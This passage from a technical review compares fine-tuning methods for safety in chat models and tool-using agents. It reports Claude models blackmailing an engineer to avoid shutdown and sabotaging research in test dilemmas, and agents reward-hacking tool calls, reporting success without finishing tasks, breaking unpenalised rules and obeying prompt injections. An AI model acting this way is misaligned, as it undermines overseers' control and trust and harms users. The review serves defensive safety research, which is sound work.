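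Adding well-chosen harmless examples to the training data worked best overall. To choose them, the researchers measured how poorly each example's answer was predicted by an aligned model and by several deliberately misaligned ones, and ranked examples by

$$\frac{\text{loss of misaligned models}-\text{loss of aligned model}}{\text{loss of aligned model}+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. An example with losses of 1.2 and 0.8 scores about 0.5, while one that both kinds of model predict equally well scores zero and would do little to hold the model in place. Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, which made the trained model's answers less coherent, so the researchers removed them. Randomly chosen examples helped less.

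### Reasons as well as actions

Training data also affects how far good behavior carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix its Claude 4 models' behavior in fictional dilemmas, where they sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers first ran SFT on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which Claude behaved well. The average rate of misbehavior over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then had Claude write new answers with extra instructions, such as to be honest and respect human decisions, and deleted the instructions before training. These answers contained more explicit reasoning about ethics, and training on the best set of them cut the rate to about 3 percent. Both runs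 used the same algorithm and answers in which Claude chose the right action, so training on the model's own correct answers was not enough to produce the larger drop.

A very different dataset, in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude only gives advice, did better still. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehavior to about 1 percent, while reaching that rate with the test-like dilemmas took about 85 million tokens. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated assessment. Most of the benefit came from having Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrite the answer to fit. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

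A model trained on situations similar to a test can learn to behave well only in those situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas similar to the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. When they added tool descriptions to the ordinary chat tasks used in reinforcement learning and varied the background instructions, performance on the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools were of no use in those tasks.

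Most of these experiments used SFT because it is quicker. Kutasov and colleagues report that the same prompts had "similar effects" in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, but give no figures.

The better answers may also have differed in ways unrelated to ethics. Such differences can mislead, as Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) show in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behavior, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. This is a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' finding that about 200 harmless examples fully restored alignment after training on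 insecure code.

This problem is less serious for Anthropic's result in one way, because the smallest dataset did best, which the amount of data can't explain. Kutasov and colleagues also got similar results after cutting some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, but they don't report matching the length of individual answers.

### How the effects compare in size

The cleanest comparisons come from studies that varied both the algorithm and the content and used the same measure throughout. The table also includes Jia and colleagues' study of reasoning models, which scored safety from 0 to 1.

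| Study | Different algorithm | Different content |
|---|---|---|
| Askin and colleagues, misaligned answers from Llama | SFT → on-policy distillation: 57.6% → 67.2% | general → mathematics prompts, on-policy: 67.2% → 24.5% |
| Jia and colleagues, AttaQ safety score | SFT → reinforcement learning, same prompts: 0.76 → 0.78 | SafeChain → STAR-1 data, both SFT: 0.37 → 0.76 |
| Kutasov and colleagues, misbehavior in dilemmas | SFT → reinforcement learning: "similar effects", no figures | correct actions → actions with ethical reasoning, both SFT: 15% → 3% |

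In the first two studies, content made a much larger difference than the algorithm, but the size of the gap depends on which alternatives the researchers compared. Comparing a very good dataset with a very bad one can make content look decisive, and few developers would knowingly distill a malicious teacher. The comparisons from Jia and colleagues and from Anthropic are closer to the choices developers actually face, because a developer might well have chosen any of those datasets in good faith.

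Cho and colleagues found a larger gap between algorithms: the share of harmful answers differed by about 28 percentage points. But their SFT and reinforcement learning models also differed in training data and in how much they learned.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the most carefully controlled comparison of post-training algorithms, but it measures mathematics and general reasoning, not safety. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems with eight algorithms in a shared codebase. At 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on that task ranged from 38.7 percent with SimPO, a relative of DPO, to 58.0 percent with a version of GRPO. The same models differed by only 0.54 points on harder mathematics and 0.47 points on general reasoning tests. The ranking also changed with model size. SimPO was the worst method at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7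 billion, where SFT barely improved on the starting model.

Li's results suggest that the algorithm hardly affects general reasoning, but it is risky to assume the same of refusals, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals while leaving general test scores intact. Even this study didn't hold the training data fully constant, since SFT used reference solutions and DPO used pairs of the model's own answers.

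None of these studies compared SFT and reinforcement learning for emergent misalignment using the same model and the same bad content, and Schreiber and Goldstein tested early stopping only with SFT. A fair test would use the same starting model and prompts for both methods, and the same grader to select answers for SFT and supply the reward for reinforcement learning. It would then compare safety at equal accuracy on the new task, with answers of similar length.

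## Choosing a fine-tuning algorithm for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to read email, query a database or send a payment, and that uses the results to choose its next step. Developers have little direct evidence about which fine-tuning algorithm makes an agent hardest to misuse. The closest matched comparison covers SFT and DPO but not reinforcement learning.

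### What changes when a model can act

*Mind the GAP* (2026) points out that a person can ignore a harmful answer from a chatbot, but a forbidden tool call may do permanent damage as soon as it runs. A model that refuses a request in words may also still act on it. The same paper cites a browser agent built on GPT-4o that pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviors after people reworded the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

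Agents also read text that outsiders wrote. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document, hoping that the agent will follow them. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that ran an attacker's code after reading instructions the attacker had put in the title of a GitHub issue. Agents can't ignore every instruction in a tool result, because some are legitimate, such as a booking system's request for a code that it has just emailed.

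Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training cannot solve this problem. Deleting a record is harmless if the user authorized it and harmful otherwise, and they say the text the model sees does not show which is the case. They recommend enforcing least privilege outside the model, so that the agent can use only the permissions its task requires. This is good advice for irreversible actions, but the argument against training goes too far. The agent can often see that a request came from a web page rather than its user, and training can greatly improve how it responds.

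### What carries over from robots and chatbots

The guarantees from smoothness regularizers don't carry over to text, which has no natural equivalent of a small sensor error. Searching for the worst case is also harder in text, as Chen and colleagues note that harmful tokens are much harder to find than harmful pixel values, which vary continuously.

The idea behind those regularizers is still useful. SA-Reg compares a policy's actions on a true observation and a false one. With an agent, a developer can compare its behavior on a tool result with and without an injection. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, train agents this way, using a method called self-distillation. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean conversation, and the model in training learns to match its next-token probabilities:

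$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(q_i\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h_i')\big),\qquad h_i'\in\{h_i,\tilde h_i\}$$

Here h_i is the clean conversation up to token i, h̃_i is the same conversation with injections, and q_i contains the frozen model's probabilities given h_i. The penalty has almost the same form as SA-Reg, but it covers text from a particular source instead of changes below a particular size. It provides no certificate because training can sample only a few of the possible injections.

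An entropy bonus is a poor way to protect an agent. Suppose an agent has 20 tools, one of which deletes files, and the reward is the same whichever tool it uses. Maximum-entropy training then favors choosing the deletion tool 5 percent of the time, which makes at least one deletion 64 percent likely over 20 steps. A KL penalty toward a model that deletes files once in 10,000 steps keeps that rate, which makes a deletion 0.2 percent likely over 20 steps.

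That protection fails if the reference model is safe on ordinary requests but follows injected instructions, because a KL penalty on injected text then keeps the agent close to the behavior the developer wants to remove. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always include a KL penalty. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that DAPO, a modification of GRPO, drops it.

### SFT, DPO and self-distillation on the same injections

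Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B with three objectives on the same tool-use conversations, with the same injections in the same places. They repeated each training run with three random seeds. They also ran DPO and self-distillation on tasks that the model had generated. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and the attack success rate on two benchmarks. AgentDyn includes tasks in which the agent must follow legitimate instructions from third parties.

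| Training | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| SFT, public data | 73.2% | 0.5% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| DPO, public data | 79.1% | 1.8% | 48.6% | 2.3% |
| Self-distillation, public data | 80.1% | 1.1% | 55.5% | 2.1% |
| DPO, model's own tasks | 82.2% | 1.0% | 55.6% | 1.6% |
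| Self-distillation, model's own tasks | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

All three objectives nearly eliminated these attacks, but after SFT the agent could complete fewer than a third of the AgentDyn tasks it could do before. A developer who looked only at attack success might have missed this loss and chosen SFT.

After training, the agents tended not to act on tool output, even when the task required it. In one task, the user asks for a password change and a tool emails a verification code. The original agent reads the code and completes the task, while the SFT agent reports success without reading it. The SFT agent failed all seven examples of this kind, and the agent trained with SecAlign++, an existing defense based on DPO, failed four. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

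Changing the training data helped about as much as changing the objective. On AgentDyn, DPO gained 7 points when it used the model's own tasks instead of the public data, about the same gain as switching from DPO to self-distillation on the public data. Most of the benefit came from designing the tasks to require guidance from a tool. Without that design, the model trained by self-distillation on its own tasks completed 56.7 percent of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 60.0 percent with it.

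Self-distillation also changed the model least. On harmless questions, KL(π₀‖π) was 0.044 for SFT, 0.029 for DPO and 0.001 for self-distillation. Self-distillation used stored conversations, so an agent can stay close to its starting model without on-policy sampling if the loss directly enforces that closeness.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the objective. DPO trained the model on answers that the original model wrote, while SFT trained it to imitate fixed target answers, so the source of the answers may explain part of SFT's poor result. The attacks were also prepared in advance. Dhouib and colleagues tried an attack that learns from the agent's responses, but in most cases the attacker never received a reward, so it learned nothing. They rightly don't count that as evidence of robustness.

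### Attacks that adapt to the agent

The ranking of control policies can reverse when the attack changes, and testing an agent only against fixed attacks can be just as misleading. Fixed injections succeeded less than 10 percent of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained with DPO to resist prompt injection, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues trace part of this weakness to DPO's reference model. DPO measures progress relative to the undefended model reading the same injected text, which is when that model behaves badly. Their SecPO loss uses the undefended model's probabilities on the clean text instead:

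$$m_{\text{SecPO}}=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x_{\text{clean}})}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right]$$

The better answer y_w does the user's task, and the worse answer y_l follows the injection. For any one pair, SecPO and DPO change the model in the same direction but weight the pair differently. Suppose β is 0.1 and an injection moves the undefended model's log-odds by 30 toward the worse answer. DPO's margin starts at 0, giving the pair a weight of 0.5, while SecPO's starts at −3, giving it a weight of 0.95. When DPO's weight has fallen to 0.05, SecPO's is still 0.5. SecPO therefore gives more weight, for longer, to the injections that most affected the original model.

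They also trained on stronger attacks, choosing the best of 240 attempts for each training example. Compared with Meta-SecAlign, this cut attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 across three adaptive attacks. Replacing the DPO loss with SecPO cut it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. With both changes, 8.8 percent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against a Qwen 3.6 27B agent when the attacker had 800 attempts per task, compared with 78.8 percent for Meta-SecAlign.

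That result is about as good as GPT-5.5's in the same test. GPT-5.5 is a far larger model with several proprietary defenses, so its score is little evidence of how any one training algorithm affects robustness. An attack success rate in a lab's system card has the same limitation, unless the card also reports results without the training in question.

Reinforcement learning can improve resistance too. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent on-policy while an attacker learned to disrupt it. The attacker earned a reward only if its injection made the agent fail a task it had completed without the injection. The table shows the share of 150 form-filling tasks that the agent completed in a simulated web environment.

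| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.9% | 81.3% |
| Attackers from training | 48.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3, an attacker not used in training | 23.0% | 30.7% |

Part of this gain may reflect greater skill. After the first stage of training, which included no attacks, the agent already completed about 54 percent of tasks against the attackers that appeared later in training. The test also records only whether the agent finished the user's task, not whether it did what the attacker wanted. The figures compare a single trained agent with its starting model, so they can't show whether SFT or DPO would have done better.

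### Harmful actions without an injection

Ordinary training for agent work can weaken safety, as benign fine-tuning does in chat models. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), training Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate code raised its success on harmful coding tasks by 28 percent and lowered its refusal rate by 17 percent. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that SFT on harmless tool-use examples raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of leaking information in a test scenario from 4.6 to 15.5 percent. Neither result shows whether reinforcement learning would have done less damage.

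SFT for safety can make an agent worse at its tasks. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3 4B on a safety dataset made it safer but cut its score on multi-step tool use from 64 to 17 percent.

The most encouraging results come from DPO. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four models on tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky, such as freeing as much disk space as possible, where the agent should work out which files matter before deleting anything. Each model learned safety first and helpfulness second, with three random seeds. To measure how much of the safety training survived, Plaut calculated

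$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

where S stands for safety training and H for helpfulness training. The result was 84 percent. If helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1 and safety training alone gave 2, for example, a model that received both in sequence would score 1.84.

DPO's reference model may help explain this. In the second stage, the reference was the model that had just finished safety training, so the implicit KL constraint favored safe behavior. Plaut did not compare DPO with SFT or reinforcement learning. The safer models were also consistently less helpful, even when trained on both goals at once. The training data included behavior that scored well on both, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options, but the models did not learn it.

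### Learning to use tools reliably

Task performance alone gives little reason to prefer one algorithm. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) compared SFT, GRPO and SFT followed by GRPO on six Qwen3 models. SFT was the most accurate in 15 of 18 comparisons where the test tasks came from the training dataset. On other datasets, GRPO won 29 of 54 comparisons, but its average lead over SFT was less than one point, and it used much more compute per example. The study did not test safety.

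Stability is a bigger concern. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 300 multi-step tasks. The table gives Qwen2.5 1.5B's average scores on similar tasks and on a different benchmark. They ran the different benchmark in both the tool-call format from training and a new one.

| Training | Similar tasks, same format | New tasks, same format | New tasks, new format |
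|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| SFT | 16.8 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| GRPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.3 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on failed tasks | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
| The same, plus written reflections on its attempts | 25.8 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

During GRPO, the model began to confuse the marker that opens a tool call with the one that ends a turn, until it produced almost nothing but these markers. In the new format it did nearly as well as before training, so it had not lost the underlying skill. SFT instead tied the skill to one format. Alternating the two methods gave the best results on similar tasks, but the model still lost more than half of its original score in the new format. The other model, Qwen3 1.7B, collapsed completely even when SFT preceded GRPO.

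A collapsed agent would pass almost any injection test, because it can't carry out an attacker's instructions either. Developers also need to repeat safety tests whenever they change the tool format. Hao and colleagues measured only task success, but safe behavior could depend on the format in the same way.

### Rewards that agents learn to game

Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent to call tools without using the results. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied research agents that earned rewards for correctly formatted tool calls and right answers. An agent can earn both rewards by running a search, ignoring the results and answering from memory. Signs of this "tool-call hacking" include relying on one tool for everything and giving the same answer when the search results change.

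To reward an agent for using evidence, Ma and colleagues sometimes replace the evidence it has cited with unrelated text. If the agent's probability of calling the evidence helpful then falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the agent earns 0.6 points. Trained with this and other such rewards, their agent scored 67.2 on a question-answering benchmark. An agent with the same tools and ordinary rewards scored 61.7, and one that only imitated expert examples scored 45.5.

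This remedy could make an agent less resistant to injection. When the agent has dismissed a search result, the training sometimes inserts a relevant passage into it, which may be false, and rewards the agent for finding the result more helpful. That teaches the agent to pay attention to evidence, but it might also teach it to trust text that an attacker wrote.

A reward that checks what the agent did is harder to game. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent with GRPO on new tasks based on its failures. The main reward required the final database to contain the right changes and the agent to have told the customer what they needed to know. The agent's success rate rose from 66.4 to 74.9 percent. For safety, such a reward should also subtract points for unauthorized changes, since GRPO agents have learned to break rules when violations weren't penalized.

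### Training choices for each disturbance

The table lists the best-supported choices. Some of the evidence comes from control policies or chat models and may not apply to AI agents.

| Expected disturbance | Training choice | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors in sensor readings | Smoothness regularizer | Good for simulated control; little relevance to text | Slower training, sometimes lower return |
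| Fixed injections in tool results | Self-distillation on clean and injected text | Fairly good: matched with SFT and DPO on one model, three seeds | Keeps the original model's mistakes |
| Injections adapted to the agent | SecPO loss and training on strong attacks | Promising: three adaptive attacks; no matched comparison with reinforcement learning | Expensive search for attacks |
| Risky but legitimate requests | DPO on safer and riskier tool use | Moderate: four models, three seeds; no other algorithm tested | Less helpful agents |
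| Later benign fine-tuning | FRPO, or safety examples in the new data | Moderate for chat models; untested for agents | Possible loss of helpfulness |
| New tool formats | Varied formats in training | Weak: inferred from failures of two small models | More data and testing |
| A reward that agents can game | Checks on evidence, final results and broken rules | Moderate for particular tasks | More work to design the reward |

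### A fair test of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

As with chat models, a fair test would start every algorithm from the same model and compare the resulting models at equal task scores. For agents, it would also use the same tools and prompt injections.

If reinforcement learning protects safety by keeping the KL distance from the starting model small, matching all the agents on that distance would hide its advantage. The researchers should therefore compare the agents twice. Matching them only on task score shows which algorithm works better in practice, and matching them on KL distance as well shows whether the algorithm matters apart from its effect on that distance. They should measure the distance on clean tasks, because a good defense has to change how the agent responds to injected text.

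Attackers should adapt their attacks to each finished agent and have the same number of attempts against each. They should also attack the starting model to check that the attacks work at all, and try every injection that succeeds against one agent on the others.

The test should score tool calls separately from final answers. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), three commercial models called a tool for 21 to 44 percent of harmful requests, and 37 to 78 percent of the responses after those calls were harmful. To detect excessive caution, the test needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and tasks that require guidance from a tool. The researchers should then fine-tune every agent on the same benign data and repeat the whole test with newly adapted attacks.

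Small differences in attack success take many attempts to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a rate of 5 percent from one of 3 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each agent needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.05\times0.95+0.03\times0.97]}{(0.05-0.03)^2}\approx 1{,}500$$

independent attempts. Ten attempts at the same task are not independent. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 4,200 attempts on 420 tasks.

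Even that compares only two particular agents. Dhouib and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points between training seeds for self-distillation on AgentDyn. With that much variation, telling apart two algorithms that average 5 and 3 percent would take roughly 14 training runs of each. The standard deviation is very uncertain because it is based on three seeds, but it suggests that three runs are far too few to detect a difference this small.

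### An office agent

Imagine a company that wants an agent to read staff email, search shared files, book rooms and send messages. One test email tells it to send the customer list to an outside address. In another task, the booking system says that it needs a code from a second email, and the agent should find the code and continue. The company trains several agents with DPO and several with GRPO until both groups complete 85 percent of ordinary tasks. Suppose that the averages are as follows (all the figures are invented):

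| | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed that need guidance from a tool | 70% | 78% |
| Adaptive attack success | 3% | 5% |
| Adaptive attack success after benign fine-tuning | 8% | 6% |

If the company plans to use the agent as it is, DPO is more secure and GRPO completes more work. If it plans to retrain the agent every month on new office tasks, GRPO is better for both security and task completion. If testing had stopped before the benign fine-tuning, DPO would have looked more secure in both cases.

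If 50 emails a year contain an attack this strong and the agent is not retrained, the expected number of successful attacks in the first year is 1.5 with DPO and 2.5 with GRPO. Either number is too high if one success can expose the customer list, so the company should require a person to approve any message that sends files outside the company, whichever algorithm it uses. A successful injection would then more often cause a mistake that staff can correct, such as a wrong room booking, and the company could give more weight to how much work the agent completes.
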